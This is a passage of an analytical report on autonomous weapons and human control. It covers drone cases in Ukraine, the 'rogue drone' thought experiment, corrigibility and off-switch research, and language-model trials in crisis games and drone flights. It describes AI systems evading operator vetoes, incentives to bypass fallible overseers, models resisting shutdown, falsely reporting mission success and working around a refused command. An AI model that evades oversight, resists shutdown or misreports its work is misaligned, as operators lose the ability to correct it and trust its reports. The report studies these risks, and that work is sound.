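*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) treats this "last mile targeting" separately from systems that are autonomous throughout an engagement. If a pilot picks a tank and the software only follows it, the pilot has still chosen the target, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. CSIS found that Ukrainian operators still made the decisions to attack in early 2025 and could override the software. But if the link fails after the pilot has picked a target, the pilot can no longer override the software to call off the attack.

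The same study reports that soldiers could learn to operate drones with autonomous features in between 30 minutes and a day. That is enough time to learn how to lock on to a target and launch, but it leaves little for learning how the drone behaves if smoke hides the target or a second vehicle drives in front of it. After the Patriot shootdowns, Hawley's team wanted operators to have thousands of hours of practice for such situations. Both kinds of automation reduce the skill needed for routine work, but not the knowledge needed when something goes wrong. The comparison is still a little unfair, since a Patriot crew supervises many tracks at once and a small drone carries one small warhead.

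Russia and Ukraine both want AI drones partly to get past jamming, make decisions faster and depend less on human operators, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). By mid-2025 Russia was using the V2U, a drone that searches for and selects targets by itself. It navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain, according to Kohanets's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*.

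CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in 2026, concludes that the V2U is probably fully autonomous. Ukrainian technicians who examined captured drones found a computer powerful enough to run the targeting software, but no communication parts that would let an operator control the drone. This physical evidence is stronger than a manufacturer's claim of autonomy. Without a link to an operator, the V2U has no lost-link procedure in the usual sense.

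### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist about an attack in about mid-2024. Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator mode", in which the drones searched for targets and attacked them without human approval. Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

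If the account is accurate, these drones were autonomous weapons by any definition, and nobody could have recalled them, even a minute after launch. Kokhanovskyy said there was "no connection to the drone at all", not even video. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the drones cut their own communications link.

The evidence is thin, though. It comes from one man in the drone business, who spoke while Ukrainian officials and defence companies were discussing whether to relax the country's ban on fully autonomous targeting of people. The government has not confirmed the test. CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and drone makers for its 2025 study and concluded that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". CSIS could easily have missed a single test, or officials may not have wanted to discuss it. Drones without a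 link also send back no video, and the later flights could show who was dead but not necessarily which drone had attacked whom, or why.

Kokhanovskyy said of the drones, "Everything it sees will be killed." That may be a good prediction if the only people in the area are enemy soldiers who are fighting, but the person launching the drone has no way to spare someone who is trying to surrender. Soldiers do surrender in Ukraine, and CSIS quotes a captured Russian who saw only drones on the battlefield until the moment of surrender. A pilot watching live video can notice raised hands and hold back. For the ten drones near Bakhmut to do the same, someone would have had to think of that case beforehand and write software that could recognise it.

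The result was not especially impressive either. The attack used ten drones against two soldiers and a truck, which is more than three per target. CSIS reports one or two per target for drones with autonomous navigation. One attack is far too few to compare the two methods, but one academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people involved.

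### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times reported the following month that the drone had used an experimental AI system to choose its target, a claim The Insider attributes to Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined wreckage.

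Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) and other reports call the drone fully autonomous, but people had reportedly narrowed its choice to one site and one type of object. In The Insider's account, operators sent it to a particular petrol station, and the drone selected the object to attack only on the last stretch of the flight, using software that its makers had reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks. It still counts as an autonomous weapon in the sense used here.

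The drone never reached a tank because it failed to get round a building near the station and exploded beside it. So far as anyone has reported, the software did not misidentify a person as a target. The three people died because of a navigation failure during an attack that was dangerous to civilians from the start, and they might have died even if the drone had reached a tank. A pilot with live video might have steered round the building or called off the attack on seeing people nearby, but not if the signal had been jammed.

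Whether anyone could have recalled the drone depends on how it was built. Ukrainian investigators say the lack of remote-control antennas suggests that such drones fly by themselves. They also recovered data from a computer module, including pictures of terrain and code listing the types of object to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the recovered modules were its Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots that costs a few hundred dollars. According to The Insider, the modules came from the wreckage of other Russian drones, but Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) places the chip in the drone that struck the petrol station. If The Insider is right, the hardware shows that Russia has drones of this type, but the link to this attack depends more on the judgment of Ukrainian officials and experts. Their account is plausible, but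 Ukraine is a party to the war and nobody has published an independent examination.

Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called this the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone causing civilian deaths. The CSIS study of Russia had already linked the V2U to civilian casualties, but casualties can include the wounded, so the two statements may not conflict.

### Limits set before launch

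An army that wants to be able to intervene has to keep a communication link to the drone open. An enemy can jam that link, trace transmissions back to the drone or its operator, or try to send false orders. A drone that operates without a link avoids these risks, but its operators can't abort its mission, recall it or give it a new task.

Some authors would therefore rely more on decisions people make in advance. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that "meaningful human control", the standard the ICRC wants states to preserve, assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They prefer a model based on mission command, in which a leader sets the purpose and constraints and leaves subordinates to work out the rest. For a drone, the constraints might be an area, a time limit and a type of target. Boulanin and colleagues also recommend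 limits like these, but in addition to human supervision.

An enemy cannot jam limits stored on the drone before launch. The commander setting them may also have hours to plan, question engineers and study test results, whereas the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute. But the commander needs to know more than an operator with live video, who has to predict only how the drone will respond to one order in a situation visible on the screen. If the drone has no link, the commander has to predict how it will respond to anything it might meet before the flight ends.

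When a drone's search is limited to one area, the commander needs to know about people well outside it. If reconnaissance shows an empty field five minutes before launch and the drone then searches the field for 15 minutes, someone walking at five kilometres an hour can cover almost 1.7 kilometres before the search ends. The drone must also be able to determine its position. If jamming blocks satellite navigation as well as contact with the operator, a drone like the V2U depends on stored photographs, and shelling may have changed the ground since they were taken.

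With a shorter time limit, fewer people could wander into the area. The commander would then need to know what the drone does when the time runs out, since it might fly home, crash or land with a live warhead. Planners face much the same choices in a lost-link procedure.

Limits on target type work only if the software recognises the targets correctly. CSIS reports that recognition models need constant updates because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and decoys. A commander who has learned how a drone behaves may therefore be launching one with different software a month later.

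The Zaporizhzhia drone apparently had limits on both area and target type. These limits protected civilians poorly because the area was a petrol station in a city, and neither limit covered the drone's ability to fly around a building. To foresee what happened, its commander would have needed to know how the drone handled obstacles close to a target and who was likely to be at the station that day.

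Hepworth and colleagues list monitoring the situation as one of the functions of mission command, along with setting the intent, roles and constraints. A commander cannot monitor a drone that sends nothing back. Among soldiers, mission command also relies on trust in a subordinate's competence, and on the subordinate understanding the purpose well enough to depart from the plan. A soldier sent to destroy fuel tanks might hold off after finding civilians beside them, even if nobody had mentioned civilians. Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" on whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command.

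Making decisions before launch also changes whom people can blame. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that once a drone is jammed, only what people did before launch still counts towards liability. Operators could escape blame because they chose a category of target and never saw the actual one. A rule requiring commanders to know more before launch might solve part of this problem, but only if they could realistically obtain that knowledge.

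As a compromise between a permanent link and none, a drone could keep its transmitter off, making it harder to locate, but still receive an abort order. The operator would get no confirmation, and jamming could block the order, but a recall would be possible whenever the signal got through. Designers would still have to decide whether a drone that receives nothing may attack.

The Fire Scout's flight is a reason to keep some link of this kind. Before take-off, the Navy had given the helicopter a route and an instruction to return to base. The software followed neither, and the crew got the helicopter back only because they could still reach it from another ground station.

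## The "rogue drone" thought experiment and the theory of interruptible machines

The Fire Scout headed for Washington because of a software flaw, and a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18 because an order had an unexpected effect in automatic mode. Neither system was rewarded for its response. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described a drone that earned points for destroying targets and attacked its operator for withholding approval. There is no evidence that such a test took place, in simulation or in the air. But the story relies on an argument that computer scientists have worked out mathematically, about when a machine that pursues a goal has an incentive to avoid being stopped.

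### What Hamilton said

Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference held in London on 23 and 24 May. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) summarised his talk for the Society in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. They wrote that in "one simulated test", an AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile (SAM) sites, while a person made the final decision on each attack.

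They also quoted Hamilton: "We were training it in simulation to identify and target a SAM threat." He said the operator sometimes told the drone not to attack a threat it had correctly identified, but the drone "got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator. The trainers then taught the drone that it would lose points for killing the operator, and it started destroying the communication tower that the operator used to hold it back.

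The Guardian reported the story as a simulation on 1 June, and news outlets around the world picked it up. A day later, the Society added a correction saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023). PolitiFact reported that the Society described the thought experiment as based on "plausible scenarios and likely outcomes". "We've never run that experiment," Hamilton said, adding that the Air Force would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

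An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run any such simulation, and suggested that the colonel's remarks had been taken out of context. But the quoted words plainly describe training in a simulation, so it is more likely that the colonel misspoke. Full Fact could not check every simulation that the Air Force and its partners might have run, and did not find out who devised the thought experiment.

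### Ten points for a target, nothing for a refusal

The drone in the story learns by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions, receives a numerical score and adjusts its behaviour to score more. Suppose the drone gets 10 points for destroying a target and none if the operator refuses the strike. If it finds 100 targets and the operator refuses 20, it scores 800 instead of 1,000. It loses the same 10 points per refusal whether the operator was protecting a hospital or had misread the screen, because the score does not record the reason.

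Training on that score alone favours any behaviour that leads to fewer refusals. Some of that behaviour is welcome. If the operator approves 90 per cent of targets in open country but only 50 per cent in towns, a drone with ten attempts can expect 90 points in open country and 50 in towns, so it will learn to search open country. Interfering with the operator would also raise the score, which does not distinguish between the two behaviours.

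The drone can learn to interfere, though, only if its actions can affect the operator's decision or the order that carries it. Such an action must also turn up in training, through trial and error or planning, and the score must count targets that the drone destroys without approval. These are all assumptions of Hamilton's story, but designers could easily change the scoring. If only approved attacks earned points, a drone that killed its operator would score nothing from then on. But the drone would still gain from every approval, including those an operator gave on bad information.

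Adding a penalty for disobedience, though it seems simpler, would deter only behaviour that somebody thought of and that the scoring software can detect. Suppose the designers deduct 500 points for attacking the operator. Avoiding the 20 refusals is worth 200 points, so a drone that attacked its operator would end up 300 points worse off. But each refusal would still lose the drone 10 points, so it could still gain up to 200 by preventing refusals in some other way, even if the penalty were 5,000. In Hamilton's story, the penalty covered attacks on the operator but not on the tower.

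In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) object to penalties because, they argue, a penalty for deception gives a capable system an incentive to look for ways to mislead people that its designers' definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare adding such a penalty to fixing a bread-burning toaster with a cooling element that competes with the heating coil.

### Making a refusal cost nothing

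Designers could instead award the drone as many points for a refusal as for a hit. If both scored 10, the drone would gain nothing by preventing refusals. But the figure has to be exact. At 8 points, the drone would still lose 2 with each refusal, and at 12 it would score more by provoking refusals, for instance by proposing targets that no operator would approve. The right figure also changes with the situation. A drone with a 60 per cent chance of hitting its target can expect only 6 points from attacking, so 10 points for a refusal would be too many.

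Soares and colleagues studied the same problem in a machine with a shutdown button. They call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Such a system at least tolerates people's attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes or builds other systems.

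Researchers have proved that too low a reward for shutting down gives the system a reason to prevent people from pressing the button, and too high a reward gives it a reason to get the button pressed. A technique called utility indifference avoids both problems by recalculating the reward for each situation, so that being shut down is always worth exactly what the system could have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The system then shuts down when someone presses the button, and it will not sacrifice any of its ordinary goal to make a press more or less likely.

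The technique has two serious faults. One is that a system built this way has no reason to give up even a little of its score to keep its subsystems stoppable. For example, if a large drone were preparing the software for several smaller ones, and including an abort function lowered its score by a single point, it would have reason to leave the function out.

The other fault is that a system can gain by arranging its own shutdown when it has bad luck. Suppose a system will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it can expect 5. If it arranges for the button to be pressed whenever the coin lands tails, it can expect 5 points more. Because the button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, the compensation for being shut down is 10, and the system can expect 10 whichever way the coin lands. A drone that worked this way could gain from provoking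 an abort whenever an attack was going badly.

Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal yet met all their requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a later method intended to meet them. The machine is meant to obey the button, neither prevent nor cause its use, and otherwise pursue its original goal. An extension covers any new systems the machine creates.

### Interrupting a machine while it learns

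*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines the narrower question of whether people can keep interrupting a system while it learns without teaching it to avoid interruptions. The paper assumes that the designers have got the score right.

In their example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important task. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. If the robot's software treats these shutdowns as part of the job, outdoor work earns at most 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Nobody intended this, and the robot can learn it without any concept of a person or an off switch.

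Whether this happens depends on how the learning method values each step. Q-learning values a step by the best action that could follow it. When a person stops the robot outside, the software records that stopping earns nothing, but its estimate for carrying a box stays at 1, so going outside keeps its value. Sarsa, a similar method, values a step by the action that actually follows, including a forced stop, so going outside loses value. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is "safely interruptible", meaning it eventually acts as though nobody will interrupt it again. They also showed that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it learns from the action it would have chosen rather than from the one forced on it.

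The proof depends on conditions that would be hard for a weapon to meet outside a simulator. While the system is learning, each press of the button must have some chance of doing nothing, because a system that was always stopped at the same point could never learn what lies beyond it. That chance shrinks towards zero. The system must also be able to get from any situation to any other and keep trying every action, which is impossible for a drone that can crash. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether their approach would extend easily to policy-search methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly and are common in robotics.

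The problem is much easier if the weapon stops learning before it enters service, because designers can train it without interruptions and add the stop function afterwards. Orseau and Armstrong regard a system that keeps learning during use as the hard case.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats a person's refusal as information for the machine, whereas the work discussed so far treats it as something the machine must accept. The machine in the paper tries to do what a person wants without knowing exactly what that is, so being switched off is evidence that its plan was bad.

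The machine can act at once, switch itself off for a score of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. A person who judges perfectly would allow every good action and block every bad one, so waiting for that person has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

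The machine gains the extra 2 points by keeping its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such a machine never does worse by waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide. It does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, even if it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good.

Real operators make mistakes. Suppose the operator blocks 30 per cent of good actions and allows 30 per cent of bad ones. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.7, which is less than the 7 the machine can expect by acting alone. Waiting is worth more than acting alone only if the error rate is below about 18 per cent.

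The kind of mistake matters as well:

| Who decides | Expected value |
|---|---|
| A perfect judge | 9 |
| The machine alone | 7 |
| An operator who approves everything | 7 |
| An operator who blocks every bad action and 30 per cent of good ones | 6.3 |
| An operator who errs 30 per cent of the time either way | 5.7 |

An operator who approves everything adds nothing, much as Hawley said of poorly trained Patriot crews, but also gives the machine no incentive to avoid oversight. The cautious operator stops every bad attack, yet on these numbers a machine built to maximise expected value would bypass that operator.

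The result depends heavily on how bad a wrong attack is. If it scores −100 instead of −20, acting alone is worth −1 and switching off is worth 0, but waiting for the judge who errs 30 per cent of the time is worth 3.3, so the machine should defer even to a poor judge. Designers who underestimate the harm of a mistaken attack therefore weaken the machine's incentive to defer.

The flat 30 per cent rate simplifies the model used by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a person errs mostly when little is at stake. Under their formula, someone who blocked 30 per cent of the +10 actions would allow only about 16 per cent of the −20 ones. Waiting would then be worth about 6, still less than 7. Their example of a poor judge is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, and they think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

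### Tired and misinformed operators

Fatigue could easily push an operator's error rate past the break-even point. Suppose that a system built on this model estimates its operator's error rate at 10 per cent early in a shift and 25 per cent near the end. At first, waiting for the operator is worth 7.9, so the system obeys an order to hold. Later, waiting is worth 6.25, and the system does better by ignoring the same order. The controls would look the same throughout the shift, so to predict the response, the operator would need to know the system's current estimate of their error rate, which could be wrong.

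A machine has more reason to defer when it is less sure of its own judgment, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that too little confidence makes it ineffective and too much makes it hard to correct. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the person is not perfectly rational, a machine leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what that person wants. In 2003, one Patriot crew correctly held fire even though its screen showed a ballistic missile and it had orders to launch. Patriot does not weigh its operators' judgment, but a system that did would have treated the crew's decision as a mistake if it was sure of its own classification.

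Misinformed operators pose a problem even when they reason perfectly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a person and a machine with different information. In its example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code suits. Code for the old system gains 3 points on that system and loses 1 on the new one. Code for the new system gains 5 points on that system and loses 5 on the old one.

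If the assistant always asks first, the person does best by refusing on the old system and agreeing on the new one, for an average of 1 point. If the assistant asks only about new-system code and runs old-system code without asking, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant therefore has a reason to bypass a person who has made no mistake and wants the same outcome.

An operator watching a frozen or delayed picture is in a similar position, since the drone's sensors may have detected something the operator has not seen. The operator may also know something the sensors cannot detect, such as a ceasefire that began five minutes ago. If the operator has all the information the machine has, the machine loses nothing by always deferring. Short of that, Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person more information made the machine defer less, so a better video link would not necessarily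 make such a drone more likely to defer.

All these results assume that the machine is already trying to serve the person's interests, which Hamilton's drone is not. *Corrigibility Transformation* calls achieving this "a difficult open problem". *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a veto is only a hindrance to a system that treats its goal as settled and gets nothing useful from human intervention. Even a machine that is trying to learn may have other ways of doing so, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might then disable its off switch, gather the information elsewhere and decide for itself.

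The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) thinks many arguments about shutdown ignore how much a machine can learn from a request to stop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* compares the machine to a dog that prefers to eat something disgusting until it is told to drop it, and then prefers to drop it. A machine that gave any weight to what people want could likewise prefer to continue until someone urgently asked it to stop. Thorstad is mainly concerned with whether AI could cause human extinction, but the point also applies to an abort order. How much the order affected a weapon would depend on whether its training had taught it to give weight to what people want, which a score based only on destroyed targets would not do.

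Thorstad also objects that some remedies make machines worse at their jobs. One method trains a system to have no preference about how long it runs. In a simple computer game where pressing a button extends play from two steps to five, such a system sometimes ends early and misses a coin it could have collected. An army might accept a less effective drone if it reliably turned back when called off, but might be less willing to accept one that also stopped early without being called off.

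### Which weapons the argument reaches

The ethicist Nathan Wood responded in War on the Rocks to the alarm over Hamilton's story. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) argues that even if the simulation had happened, it would have been no reason to abandon autonomous weapons. Developers test new weapons "specifically to find such problems", and a drone that fired on its operator would fail the Pentagon's review. If every published failure led to calls for a ban, Wood adds, developers would learn to hide failures.

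This is a good answer to anyone who took the story as proof that such drones are uncontrollable. It is less reassuring about drones that pass their tests. If the operator in a trial approves all 100 targets, the drone scores 1,000 whether or not it would interfere with a refusal, so testers can't tell from the score whether it would. Wood accepts that testing is never really complete, and also mentions a proposed benchmark that rewards military robots for finding new ways to fight when they are poorly equipped for a task. In a sense, the drone in the story did just that. Developers who want such inventiveness will have to make sure that robots don't use it to get around the operator's veto.

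A more basic objection is that most autonomous weapons in service follow simple, fixed rules, as the ICRC pointed out, and do not learn from rewards while in use. When a Patriot operator withholds fire, the system does not lose points or adjust its software to prevent the next refusal. The same is true of a drone whose camera software learned to recognise tanks from labelled pictures. Soares and colleagues say that a simple system can easily be made to shut down at the press of a button. The problem they describe begins when a system is capable enough to consider disabling the button or manipulating the people who might press it.

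The objection has limits, because software that stops learning before it enters service still keeps what it learned. If simulated operators refused some attacks during training, and the drone scored higher by making refusals less likely, the frozen software would still behave that way. The argument therefore applies to weapons trained with rewards, if interventions lower the score and the weapon's actions can affect whether an intervention happens or succeeds. It applies more strongly to weapons that keep learning in the field. It could also apply to systems that receive no score in use but plan their own way to a goal, including language-model agents, because some language models in experiments have kept working after a warning that they were about to be shut down.

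Designers of a narrow system can block the worst outcome without changing what the software learned. They can put the weapon's final release on a separate circuit that only the operator's signal can close. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to rely on such barriers with a machine more intelligent than its makers, because it might find a way around them. But if a drone's software only steers and aims, engineers can list everything it controls and check that the circuit is not on the list.

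## Language models in simulated crises and drone trials

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model plans and takes actions through software tools or machines. Nobody can draw up a table of its responses like the four-cell one that shows how a Patriot launcher responds in each operating mode. The model has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a passage. When used as an agent, it receives an order in ordinary words and a list of tools, such as "take off" or "fly to this point". It picks a tool, reads the result and picks again until it indicates that the job is finished.

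If an operator sends such a drone the message "Hold off for now", it might circle, fly home, or drop one target and search for another. The response can depend on the exact words, on what the operator wrote ten minutes earlier and on what the last tool returned. It can also vary when all of these stay the same, because most language models generate text partly at random. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, repeated 17 simulated drone flights that language models had already completed successfully, and three of the repeats failed.

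Agents are useful because they are flexible, but that flexibility also makes them hard to predict. In the same study, a fixed script flew the routine missions faster than the models and with exact timing, and Ramos Silva and Burke consider a script the better controller for any task that people can specify in advance. But in one mission, the models were told to fly to the nearest hospital without being given its name. They had to look it up on a map service, and they succeeded in 37 of 51 trials. An agent might likewise respond sensibly to an order that no programmer foresaw, but the operator would still need to know in advance what the agent will treat as sensible.

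### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put language models in charge of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total.

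On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each action a number between −95 and 1,000, which the models could not see. A first tactical nuclear strike, meaning one on a military target, was assigned 450.

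The side that acted at the higher level of escalation gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' levels, and a big enough lead won the game. These rules reward escalation, because a model that held back while its rival did not would lose territory regardless of its reasoning.

Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at 125 or above, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps higher. Only the model whose action was replaced was told that the change was an accident. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games.

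Nine games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. Claude won eight of its twelve games against other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini won four. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of all games. Full nuclear war broke out three times, always in games with a deadline. No model ever used any of the eight options for giving ground.

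GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two conditions:

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) | 900 (between a threat to cities and a final warning) |
| Times it reached 450 or higher | 1 of 6 | 8 of 8 |

The bottom row counts both sides of a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. If those 14 results were independent, chance would produce a split this lopsided only about three times in a thousand. Someone who had studied GPT-5.2 only in the games without a deadline would have called it cautious, perhaps too cautious to defend itself, and would have been badly wrong about the games with a deadline.

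Its rivals made much the same mistake within single games. In a game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns doing less than it threatened. Gemini noted this pattern and predicted an all-out conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into full nuclear war. Payne writes in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a short account of the study, that opponents did not foresee the escalation.

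The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-5.2 ever chose full nuclear war. According to the main text, it chose actions at 725 and 950 in two games, and accidents raised both to 1,000 (full nuclear war). Three footnotes describe the same wars as deliberate choices. The main text is probably right, since it gives the original choices and quotes GPT-5.2's plan for strikes "strictly limited to military targets". An onlooker who sees only the attack can't tell whether it was a malfunction or a decision.

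It is harder to tell whether the deadline itself caused the change, because Payne used different stories for the two conditions. In one deadline scenario, he told the models that success required "decisive nuclear action" and that the side that hesitated would face annihilation. One game in that scenario ended on turn 5 of a possible 15, long before the deadline. A race for mineral deposits provides better evidence, because its instructions mentioned neither nuclear weapons nor national survival. GPT-5.2 still reached between 450 and 725 in that race, but never went above 450 without a deadline. However, the winner of the race took everything, which also raised the stakes. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Running every scenario twice, with and without the sentence that sets the deadline, would separate them much better.

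The results of these games do not measure how often a language model would ignore an abort order. The models played heads of state and had no operator to give one, so a model that launched a nuclear strike was not disobeying anyone. The announcements that turned out to be false were made to an enemy, in a game that allowed bluffing, and a model might be more honest with its own side.

The simulated crises are relevant to how an operator forms a mental model of an autonomous weapon. Payne recommends testing models both with and without time pressure, and expects armed forces to use them soon in combat decisions well below the nuclear level. A drone also has a deadline when it is low on fuel or its target is about to drive into a tunnel. Operators are quite likely to want to call off an attack at such a moment, and they would learn little about how the drone would respond from a record of aborts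 on quiet training flights.

### Language models flying real drones

Ramos Silva and Burke, engineers at the University of California, Irvine, connected language models to small quadcopters. The model gave high-level commands from the ground, a server checked each one, and the drone's autopilot controlled the flight. The aircraft weighed less than 250 grams and flew in netted cages, no higher than three metres and no faster than two metres a second, while a safety pilot held a radio kill switch.

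The study scored 27 real flights, of which 25 passed. One task was to roll an imaginary die to pick a compass direction, move one metre that way and land. Models from five companies all managed this on both aircraft used for the task, but the ten pairings of model and aircraft needed twenty attempts in total, and a sixth model succeeded only on its fifth try. Ramos Silva and Burke did not score the repeat attempts, so 25 out of 27 probably overstates how reliable the models were. They call the flights demonstrations and do not claim a success rate.

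The trials did not test a change of plan in flight or an ambiguous order. In both the die task and the simulated flights, the model received all its instructions in one message at the start. The trials show that a language model can carry out an order it has just received, but they provide almost no evidence about contested missions, in which a second order contradicts the first.

During the trials, the safety pilot used the kill switch in flight on both aircraft. The switch acted directly on the autopilot, bypassing the model. A model can also request an emergency stop, but this takes at least one turn of reading and replying, and cutting the motors takes two. A turn typically lasted between 0.6 and 3.1 seconds, depending on the model, but had no upper limit. In 3.1 seconds, a drone at the trials' top speed flies about six metres, the width of the outdoor cage. At 100 kilometres an hour,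 it would fly 86 metres. Ramos Silva and Burke call a stop requested by the model "the weakest stop in the system" and conclude that emergency stops should not depend on a language model.

More than a thousand simulated flights in the same study revealed other problems that would matter to someone trying to intervene. The models had no clock, and when asked to hover for about ten seconds, they came within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 trials. In about half the trials, they moved on before eight seconds had passed. An operator who told an armed drone to wait ten seconds while someone checked the target could not rely on it to wait that long.

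An operator also could not rely on the agent's own account of what it had done. Of the 1,037 scored flights, real and simulated, 124 failed, and the model reported success in half of those. In 23 cases the server had sent a true message that was easy to misread. Most often it returned "success" when it had accepted a command to move, and the model treated this as confirmation that the drone had arrived. An agent might likewise report that it had broken off an attack when it had only sent the command to turn away.

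On one real flight, a model found that the aircraft was already armed and that its take-off command had been refused. It checked the flight mode and got the drone into the air with a different command. This was welcome because everyone wanted the drone to fly, but an operator may block a command to keep a drone on the ground. An agent that treats the refusal as a technical obstacle could look for a way round it. Hamilton's drone was scored in a way that gave it a reason to get round its operator, but an agent could do so without that incentive, simply by being good at solving problems.

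Fixed limits outside the model were much easier to predict than the model's own behaviour. In 110 simulated trials, models received an order to fly a drone to a point 50 kilometres away, outside the permitted area. The models declined in 48 trials and sent the command in the other 62, and the server rejected it every time. An operator could not have known whether a model would send the command, but could have known that the drone would stay inside the boundary.

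Most of the models ran in their developers' data centres. A drone flown this way needs a link to the model as well as one between the model and the operator, and jamming could disrupt either. Running the model nearby would remove one of these links, but the three models small enough to run missions on a laptop failed most of them.

### Whether trained obedience carries over

In laboratory experiments, some language models have failed to obey orders to shut down. Developers try to train models to accept correction, or to be what Soares and colleagues call corrigible. They can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so an operator needs to know whether it will still accept correction on the battlefield.

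*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is an Anthropic study based mostly on retraining two older Claude models. It tested them in fictional dilemmas where a model could pursue its goal by unethical means. Nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour in the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary conversations. That had been enough for chatbots, but it did not carry over well to agents that act through tools. A model that flies a drone is such an agent, so its good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence of how it will behave in flight.

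To reduce bad behaviour, researchers trained a model on dilemmas very like those in the test. About 10,000 examples of good behaviour lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the model's reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with a larger set.

A very different set of examples, in which a person faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, worked just as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. Learning to give good advice improved how the model acted when it had tools of its own, even though the two situations are fairly different. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit, whereas training on close copies of the test had not improved results on audits that differed from the training examples.

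Anthropic had used such close copies in training two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero on part of the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than later Claude models. If an army trained a drone's language model on the same abort drills it used for the acceptance test, the drone could likewise pass the test and still misbehave in unfamiliar situations.

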